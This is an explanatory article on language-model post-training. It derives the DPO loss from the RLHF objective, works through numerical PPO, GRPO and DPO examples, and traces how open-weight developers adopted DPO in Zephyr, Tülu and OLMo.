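# Why open-weight developers adopted DPO while frontier laboratories kept reinforcement learning

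## How PPO and DPO learn from the same preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a language model learns to produce answers that score highly with a second model, the reward model, which is used in place of human judges. Both methods are part of post-training, the training done after a model has learned to predict text, which aims to make it useful, safe or better at reasoning.

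Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, quickly adopted DPO. Frontier laboratories, which train models at or near the highest capability of their time, mostly kept reward models and reinforcement learning, first with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and later with its successors. The two groups overlap because some frontier laboratories release open weights. DPO and PPO-based RLHF can start from the same dataset and, in theory, have the same optimal model, but they train toward it in different ways.

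### One preference pair and where it comes from

Suppose the prompt is "Why does the moon change shape?" One answer is that the sun lights half of the moon and people on earth see that half from changing angles. Another is that the earth's shadow causes the change. A labeler marks the first as better. The prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ together form a preference pair.

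*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI gathered such pairs at scale and used them. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which only continued text, and produced InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions. Contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers, most of them from the SFT models, for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

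The labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so no set of scores could reproduce all their choices. The next stage therefore needs a rule that turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a labeler prefers one to the other.

### The reward model and the objective

The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that

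$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w) + \exp r(x,y_l)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

Nobody observes the hidden reward, so RLHF estimates it. The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. For each pair it minimises

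$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. If it scores the two moon answers 1.2 and 0.4, the implied chance that a judge prefers the first is 69% and the loss is 0.37. Training widens the gap on pairs like this one, while pairs on which labelers disagree pull the scores back together.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues fixed this free constant by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. DPO's derivation depends on the loss using only the difference.

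The aim is now a model that writes high-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning has its own word for the model in training, the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. A policy that chased the score alone would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective subtracts a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

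Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen earlier copy of the policy, usually the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy shifts towards text that is improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

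### One step of PPO

The objective's first term averages over text that the policy samples. A choice between discrete tokens (the word fragments these models read and write) has no derivative, so ordinary gradient training cannot pass through the sampling step. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by sampling answers, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more probable. PPO is one such procedure. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, and Ouyang and colleagues applied it to InstructGPT.

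PPO uses four models. The policy and the value model are trained together, while the reference model and the reward model stay frozen. The value model predicts, from the prompt and the answer so far, how much reward the finished answer will earn. Some descriptions, such as *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), count three models because they leave out the reward model.

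At the start of each PPO step, the policy samples an answer to each prompt in a batch. InstructGPT used batches of 512 prompts. For the moon prompt, the policy writes a new answer, and the two in the dataset aren't used. The labeler's preference between those two now affects training only through the reward model's parameters.

The reward model then scores the finished answer, and PPO subtracts a penalty based on how the answer's log-probability under the policy differs from that under the reference model. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so even a likely answer has a large negative value. Suppose the new answer scores 1.2, its log-probability is -38 under the policy and -41 under the reference, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The difference is 3, so the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 0.9. InstructGPT applied the penalty token by token, with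 a much smaller $\beta$ of 0.02.

Next comes the advantage, the amount by which the outcome beat the prediction. If the value model expected 0.6 before the first token, an answer worth 0.9 did better than expected by 0.3. PPO computes an advantage for every token, building it from the changes in the prediction as the answer unfolds. Without discounting, the change at token $t$ is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

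where $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction at that point and $r_t$ is any reward or penalty that arrives there. The advantage of a token is a weighted sum of this change and the later ones. Credit can therefore fall on the sentence that made an answer good instead of spreading evenly over all of it.

The last part is the update. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy as it stood when it sampled the batch. For each token PPO maximises

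$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. Once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more probable, raising it further brings no gain, and its gradient vanishes. The minimum leaves corrections alone: if a token with a negative advantage has become more probable by accident, the full penalty still applies. Clipping matters a good deal in practice. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with $\epsilon$ at 0.2 and -0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty, where a random policy scores 0. The value model meanwhile trains to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

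This procedure limits the policy's movement in two ways. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, measured from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which changes at every step, while the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the fixed reference model.

Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 answers into eight minibatches, trained on the batch once, and then sampled a new one. Over a full run, the policy generated 256,000 answers to about 31,000 different prompts, none of which needed a human label. Training also lowered the model's scores on some public language benchmarks. Raising $\beta$ a hundredfold did not fix this, but mixing in further training on ordinary pretraining text mostly did, and OpenAI trained the models it named InstructGPT this way.

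### GRPO and rewards from a check

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's sampling and clipping but drops the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, notes.

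PPO and GRPO don't require a learned reward model. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a program with a test suite, a simple check can assign a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer in a group of four is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about -0.58. The check replaces both the reward model and the preference pairs, since nobody has to compare two answers. This works only for tasks that have such a check, which excludes tasks like explaining the moon's phases.

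GRPO and verifiable rewards are separate techniques, though readers often confuse them because GRPO became popular for reasoning tasks. The GRPO runs in *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, trained on labels that came from checking the answers.

### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues begin with the objective above, reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and look for a way to solve it without the sampling loop. The derivation takes four steps. Lambert sets out the algebra line by line in the same order in *Lecture 6*, which accompanies his textbook.

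**Step 1: the optimal policy.** Fix a prompt. Maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average, over the policy's answers, of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This has nearly the form of a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator on the right. The denominator is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the only obstacle is that these products do not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing by their sum,

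$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

repairs that. $Z(x)$, the partition function, depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model but not on the policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best. What remains to minimise is a true KL divergence. It reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, which gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

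When $\beta$ is small, modest differences in reward produce large differences in behaviour. With $\beta$ at 0.1, for example, if one answer's reward is 0.3 higher than another's, the odds of the model giving that answer rather than the other are multiplied by $e^3$, or about 20.

**Step 2: the reward in terms of the policy.** Take logarithms of both sides and rearrange:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

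Every reward function has an optimal policy, and this equation recovers the reward from that policy. But $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows $50{,}000^{100}$ answers of a hundred tokens each.

**Step 3: substitution into Bradley-Terry.** The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels:

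$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Adding the same constant to the rewards of both responses doesn't change which one the model predicts people will prefer. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the constant themselves, using a bias term. In the derivation of DPO, the term containing the partition function, which is impractical to compute, is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

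**Step 4: the loss and its gradient.** Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$. Each answer's scaled log-ratio, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, is its implicit reward. Now fit the policy to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood, as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

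averaged over the dataset. It is the reward model's loss with one substitution: the implicit reward stands where the reward model's score stood. Hence the subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

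A descent step along it raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front is a weight between 0 and 1: close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round, close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a cruder method that raises one probability and lowers the other with no such weight. On summarisation it produced strings of one repeated word. (Anyone checking the algebra should use the gradient in the body of their paper, since the appendix prints the weight with its signs reversed. Lambert's version agrees with the body.)

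Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function has an equivalent that can be written as a log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. Two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and each family of such functions contains exactly one member of DPO's form. The argument is idealised because it assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is true of the judges and that the policy can be any probability distribution, whereas a real run has a particular network and a finite set of pairs.

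### What "closed form" refers to

The closed-form solution often mentioned in accounts of DPO is the formula for the optimal policy in step 1. Nobody can use that formula directly to generate text, because it contains $Z(x)$. DPO uses it to derive a loss, but still trains the network on that loss by gradient descent, like any other classifier. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and the RMSprop optimiser, with a learning rate that rose to one millionth over the first 150 steps.

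In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert writes that DPO takes gradient steps towards the optimal solution, which is literally what it does. He also writes that it "steps exactly to the solution" that $\beta$ sets, but this holds at most for the ideal minimum of the loss. Where an actual run ends up depends on the data, the network, the learning rate and when the developer stops training.

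PPO's KL penalty applies to the answers the policy is generating at that point in training. DPO does not measure the KL divergence while it trains. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO's constraint as implicit, entering through the reference model in the log-ratios. DPO computes these log-ratios only for the answers in the dataset.

### The pair with numbers

The two moon answers from earlier can illustrate a DPO step partway through training, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. Each answer goes once through the policy and once through the reference model, and DPO needs only the resulting four log-probabilities to compute the loss.

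| Answer | Log-probability, policy | Log-probability, reference | Log-ratio | Implicit reward (× 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | -40 | -42 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Rejected | -45 | -44 | -1 | -0.1 |

The scaled margin is 0.2 minus -0.1, which is 0.3. The implied probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer is $\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.574, and the loss is $-\log 0.574$, about 0.554. When a DPO run starts from its own reference model, the policy and the reference are initially identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the implied probability is one half, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693, regardless of the data.

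The pair's weight in the gradient has fallen only from 0.5 to about 0.43, even though the policy has already multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by about 20, relative to the reference model. The weight is still high because $\beta$ is small. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues chose for summarisation, the same log-probabilities would give a margin of 1.5, a loss of about 0.20 and a weight of about 0.18. A larger $\beta$ makes the pair's weight fall after a smaller shift, and the policy stays nearer to the reference.

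Only the gap counts, so the loss can fall even while the chosen answer itself becomes less probable.

RLHF with PPO uses each preference pair only to train the reward model, which then scores new answers that the policy generates. The policy learns from those scores. DPO trains the policy directly on the pair, without generating any answers during training.

### Fixed answers and fresh answers

This last difference comes from the data source, not the loss. *DeepSeekMath* treats every post-training method as a combination of a data source, a reward function and an algorithm, and the data source determines whether training is online or offline. Online training uses answers that the policy generates and a judge scores during training, while offline training uses a dataset fixed beforehand.

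Standard PPO is online, because its probability ratio compares the current policy with the recent copy that generated the batch. The DPO loss can be computed on any pair of answers to the same prompt, whatever their source, so a developer can download a preference dataset and start training. Rafailov and colleagues describe a standard recipe in which the reference model generates both answers and people label them, but note that in practice one would prefer to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated a public dataset's answers is unavailable, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers alone and use it as the reference, which narrows the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the data.

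Data is called on-policy when the answers come from the model being trained or a very recent copy of it. Offline data can start out on-policy. Suppose an SFT model writes two answers to every prompt, people label them, and DPO then trains that same model on the result. The first gradient step uses the model's own text, but by the thousandth step the model has changed and the dataset still contains the original SFT model's answers. A dataset of other models' answers is off-policy from the start.

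A developer can also refresh the pairs during training. In online DPO, the current policy generates two answers to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and a step on the usual DPO loss updates the policy before it generates the next pair. The judge may be a person, another language model or a reward model. If answers can be checked for correctness, the check can serve as the judge, with a correct answer as the chosen one and a wrong answer as the rejected one. Lambert describes online DPO and a variant, Discriminator-Guided DPO (D2PO), in which a reward model labels new answers during training. Both methods bring back the sampling that DPO had made unnecessary, and D2PO also brings back the reward model.

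Between these extremes, developers can run DPO in rounds, in which they train the model, sample answers from it, have those answers labeled, and train again. RLHF can update its reward model in a similar way. Ouyang and colleagues collected some of their comparisons on answers from policies already trained with PPO, so that the next reward model would learn from more recent text. Offline DPO and PPO therefore differ in both the loss and the source of the answers, and a gap in their results could come from either.

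## How DPO spread among open-weight developers

Rafailov and colleagues released the DPO paper on 29 May 2023, but the first chat model to draw wide attention to the method did not appear until October. Until then, developers of open-weight models lacked both good preference data and settings that made DPO work well.

### Open chat models in early 2023

Most open chat models of early 2023 had only supervised fine-tuning. Lambert (2024) lists them by date in *Life after DPO*, a lecture at Stanford. Alpaca, released on 13 March, was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Vicuna, released on 30 March, was fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted through a sharing tool. Dolly, released in April, used 15,000 examples written by people. Supervised fine-tuning needs only prompts with good answers, and OpenAI's models had written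 the answers used for Alpaca and Vicuna.

RLHF required preference pairs, a reward model and a PPO implementation that ran stably. In a later lecture on DPO, Lambert recalls that many groups were still struggling to reproduce the pipeline when the DPO paper came out. StableVicuna was an early exception. Its developers trained it with PPO in April 2023, on public preference data from Anthropic, Stanford and the volunteer project OpenAssistant.

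Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, ranked data first among the obstacles. They counted the publicly available, human-labeled preference pairs: about 18,000 from OpenAssistant, 20,000 from OpenAI's WebGPT project, 93,000 from OpenAI on summarisation, and 118,000 from Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness. Size can't have been the only problem, because Anthropic's set was nearly twice as large as the one on which DPO later succeeded. They also complained that the existing sets covered too few kinds of task. Preliminary results in Lambert's Stanford lecture are consistent with this. DPO on Anthropic's data, which he describes as noisy, slightly improved a 13-billion-parameter model's chat, safety and truthfulness, while DPO on Cui and colleagues' new dataset produced a larger improvement.

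### Preference pairs without human labelers

That dataset, UltraFeedback, uses GPT-4 in place of InstructGPT's contractors. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they collected answers from four models picked at random from a pool of 17 chat models, which ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard down to Alpaca, for a total of 255,864 answers. They deliberately included several sizes of the same model family. If one family's answers had all been good and another's all bad, a model in training could have learned to reward a family's style rather than quality.

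GPT-4 then graded each answer from 1 to 5, separately for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It used written criteria for each grade, gave a reason for each score, and saw all four answers to a prompt at once so that the scores would be consistent. Four answers yield up to six comparison pairs, and the whole dataset contains 340,025 pairs.

Cui and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on these machine judgements would agree with people. On four sets of human preferences, it picked the answer that people preferred 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open reward model with results on all four sets. GPT-4's grades therefore carried information about human preferences, and a group without a labeling budget could now download pairs for many kinds of task. The grades still depended indirectly on human labelers, since GPT-4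 had itself learned from human feedback, but nobody had to pay for new human labels.

Cui and colleagues trained a reward model and improved a chat model with PPO rather than DPO. They also improved it with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model is used to pick the best. Other developers then turned the same data into the best-known training set for DPO.

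### Zephyr and Tülu 2

A team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, was the first to do so with wide success. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) reduced UltraFeedback to one pair per prompt, or about 64,000 pairs. If the four answers to the question about the moon had average grades of 4.5, 4, 3.25 and 2, the answer with 4.5 would become the chosen one, and the rejected one would be drawn at random from the other three. The team wanted varied and hard pairs, and always rejecting the worst answer would have made the two answers in each pair easier to tell apart.

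They built Zephyr-7B-beta from Mistral 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, they ran DPO for three passes over the pairs, with $\beta$ at 0.1, batches of 32 and a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

A month later the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, applied the same recipe to Meta's Llama 2 at three sizes and called the resulting models Tülu 2. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept Zephyr's learning rate and its three passes over the data. They used a filtered version of Zephyr's dataset, which at one pair per prompt contains at most about 64,000 preference pairs. They were surprised that these settings also worked for the 70-billion-parameter model, then the largest that anyone had publicly trained with DPO.

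Both teams reported results on two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades a model's answers in short conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often, across 805 prompts, GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model.

| Model | MT-Bench before DPO | MT-Bench after DPO | AlpacaEval before DPO | AlpacaEval after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
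| Zephyr 7B | 6.64 | 7.34 | 85.7% | 90.6% |
| Tülu 2 7B | 6.30 | 6.27 | 73.9% | 85.1% |
| Tülu 2 13B | 6.70 | 7.00 | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| Tülu 2 70B | 7.49 | 7.89 | 86.6% | 95.1% |

Zephyr's score of 7.34 drew attention because it was higher than the 6.86 scored by Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with RLHF on large amounts of human feedback. Llama 2 Chat still scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval, at 92.7%.

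DPO explains only part of Zephyr's success. Before DPO, Zephyr already scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, more than Tülu 2 7B reached after DPO with nearly the same preference data and settings. Much of Zephyr's lead therefore came from its different base model and fine-tuning examples. Tunstall and colleagues also ran a shorter test with a single pass of each method. DPO raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00, but AlpacaEval rose only from 85.7% to 86.1%, well within its margin of error. Further supervised fine-tuning on the best UltraFeedback answers lowered both scores. A model trained with DPO but no prior supervised fine-tuning scored only 4.76 on MT-Bench and did not learn the format of a conversation.

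GPT-4's role as judge is another reason for caution, because it graded both the training pairs and the two benchmarks. Tunstall and colleagues concede that GPT-4 favours long answers and models that learned from its output. Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval were almost twice as long as those of the DPO-trained Tülu 2 7B. Zephyr's result on the TruthfulQA benchmark also calls for caution, because UltraFeedback contains prompts from that benchmark. Ivison and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of their comparisons because of this overlap.

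DPO's results were less impressive on benchmarks without a GPT-4 judge. At 70 billion parameters, it changed knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding scores by less than 3 points in either direction. The score on questions in many languages fell from 53.6 to 35.8, probably because the training data was mostly English. This lowered the average over all seven benchmarks from 73.8 to 72.1. Without the multilingual test, the average would have risen by about one point, almost entirely because of AlpacaEval. In 2023, then, DPO improved open models' chat answers as rated by GPT-4 but had little effect on their other abilities.

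Some open developers kept using reinforcement learning. Lambert points to Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers trained a reward model on a new set of GPT-4 rankings. It scored 8.09 on MT-Bench, higher than every model of the time except GPT-4. But the data and settings for Zephyr and Tülu 2 were already public, and the DPO loss takes about four lines of code. In his later lecture, Lambert credits Zephyr and Tülu 2 with setting off a surge of post-training research.

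### Finding settings, and changing the loss

Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with DPO at a learning rate one-fortieth of the rate they had used for supervised fine-tuning of the same model. Lambert calls such low rates weird and counts them among the Zephyr project's discoveries, although Rafailov and colleagues had already used a rate only twice as high. Ivison and colleagues say that stable training required such a low rate.

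Even so, nobody has found one setting that works everywhere. For Ai2's next model family, Tülu 3, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, tried Zephyr's settings again on a newer model and the UltraFeedback pairs. The average score over their benchmarks fell from 55.7 to 55.2. They then turned to a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right).$$

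Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward from the DPO loss, $\beta$ times the log-ratio. In ordinary DPO, a long answer can have a large log-ratio just because it has more tokens, and dividing by $|y|$ removes that advantage. It also makes the log-ratios much smaller, so $\beta$ has to be larger. For example, a log-ratio of 2 over 40 tokens is 0.05 per token. With a $\beta$ of 5, the implicit reward per token is 0.25, close to the 0.2 that ordinary DPO gives with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

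With this loss and unchanged data, six combinations of learning rate, $\beta$ and number of passes gave average scores from 46.8 to 57.3. Cutting the passes from three to one, with everything else equal, raised the score from 53.4 to 57.3. A team that tried a single setting in the summer of 2023 could easily have concluded that DPO did not work. The best learning rate also depended on the model and the data. *Tülu 3* reports final rates of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for 8 billion parameters and $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for 70 billion. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that Ai2 tested five rates for OLMo 2 and got the best results with $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

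Other researchers made larger changes to the loss. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic function with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, $1/(2\beta)$. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so a model can widen it without limit on pairs it has memorised, while IPO penalises a gap beyond the target. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) replaces the pairs with single answers marked good or bad, such as by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a chat product. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss, which combines fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and removes the reference model. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) also drops the reference model. It compares the two answers' average log-probability per token and requires the chosen answer's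 average to be higher by a set margin.

### DPO before reinforcement learning

By late 2024 the leading fully open recipe, Tülu 3, used both DPO and reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues started from Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained it in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, length-normalised DPO, and PPO with verifiable rewards, which they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

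Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 preference pairs and its 70-billion-parameter model on 334,302, many more than Zephyr had used. Lambert and colleagues produced most of the pairs with an updated version of the UltraFeedback procedure, in which newer models wrote the answers and GPT-4o graded them. They added some pairs in which Tülu 3's own fine-tuned model had written one of the answers. To train the models to follow precise instructions, they had GPT-4o relax one condition in a prompt, such as a word limit, and used an answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected answer to the original.

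In Lambert and colleagues' tests of this procedure, new prompts improved the trained model, but extra pairs from the same prompts did not. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining its answers barely changed the average score. The choice of judge hardly mattered. The trained model averaged 57.3 when GPT-4o graded the answers and 57.2 when the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B graded the same ones, so open developers no longer depended on a closed model for grading. The final mix beat plain UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger. The researchers suspect that the larger model was already too capable to gain much from UltraFeedback, most of whose answers came from weaker models.

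Later work supports the view that the original pairs had become a poor choice for DPO. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares ways of selecting the two answers for each pair, with the same base model each time. DPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs raised the average of four benchmarks by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.046 for randomly selected pairs and 0.137 for pairs selected by a newer method named DeltaQwen. But when the same pairs trained a reward model, the original pairs improved its benchmark score by 0.295 and DeltaQwen's by only 0.100. Good data for DPO can therefore be quite different from good data for a reward model, which complicates any comparison of the two methods on one shared dataset.

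Ai2 released the Tülu 3 models from each stage, so each stage's contribution can be measured. The scores below are averages over benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, chat and safety. The set of benchmarks differs slightly for the largest model.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
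| Tülu 3 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO raised the average score by between 2.1 and 4.1 points, and RLVR by between 0 and 1.1. Much of DPO's gain again came from AlpacaEval, this time in a version that corrects for the length of answers. At 70 billion parameters, the AlpacaEval score rose from 26.3 to 49.6, which accounts for more than half of the improvement in the average. But the rest of the gain was broader than in Tülu 2. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 to 42.0 at the smallest size and from 53.7 to 62.3 at the middle one. Safety scores fell, however, dropping at the smallest size from 93.1 to 87.2 with DPO and then to 85.5 after RLVR.

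RLVR covered a narrower set of tasks. It used about 30,000 prompts with checkable answers, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions such as writing a required number of paragraphs. It raised the smallest model's score on grade-school mathematics from 84.3 to 87.6 and barely changed most other scores. In the 405-billion-parameter model, DPO had lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR then raised it to 67.3.

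These gains depend on the order of the stages, since RLVR came after DPO and could add only the improvements DPO had not already made. Lambert and colleagues also ran RLVR directly after supervised fine-tuning. That model reached the same rewards on the training problems as the one that started from DPO, but it moved further from its starting point and usually did worse on test problems. They used the same benchmarks to choose the final RLVR models from intermediate versions, so the smallest differences, such as the 0.4 points at 8 billion parameters, deserve little weight.

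Ai2 used the same three stages, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, for OLMo 2 in early 2025 and for Olmo 3 at the end of that year. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two main lines of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both lines went through all three stages, and Ettinger and colleagues report gains at every stage for the Think models.

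DPO served a different purpose in the Think models than in Zephyr. Ettinger and colleagues used it to extend the model's reasoning beyond what supervised fine-tuning alone could teach and to prepare it for reinforcement learning, with pairs built to contrast a better answer with a worse one. In the Instruct models, they used DPO partly to keep answers short by controlling the length of the answers in the pairs, and the models' answers stayed short through the RLVR that followed. Reinforcement learning had also spread beyond mathematics and precise instructions to coding and general chat, for which developers had previously used DPO. After the first release, Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning of the larger Think model and produced a better model, Olmo 3.1 Think. For a separate series, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, Ai2 applied RLVR directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO,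 so that researchers could study reinforcement learning by itself.

Developers outside Ai2 also used DPO or related methods. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 first with offline DPO and then with online GRPO. Hugging Face trained its small SmolLM3 models with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO, and Liquid AI trained its small LFM2 models with a related, length-normalised preference loss. Meta, a frontier laboratory that releases open weights, used DPO to train Llama 3.

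Attention has since moved away from DPO. In his lecture on DPO, Lambert compares the excitement about DPO methods in 2024 with that about reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026. By then, DPO had become one of several interchangeable steps in a longer process.

### How far the recipes are evidence for DPO

Published recipes show that these developers used DPO, and the releases from each stage show that it improved their models on the benchmarks they chose. But they are a poor sample of developers in general. Tülu 2, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 all come from one institute, and Nathan Lambert, whose lectures supply much of the history above, is an author of *Zephyr*, both Tülu papers and *Olmo 3*. Few groups publish everything. When Lambert and colleagues checked the public ranking Chatbot Arena in November 2024, none of the top 50 models had publicly available post-training data.

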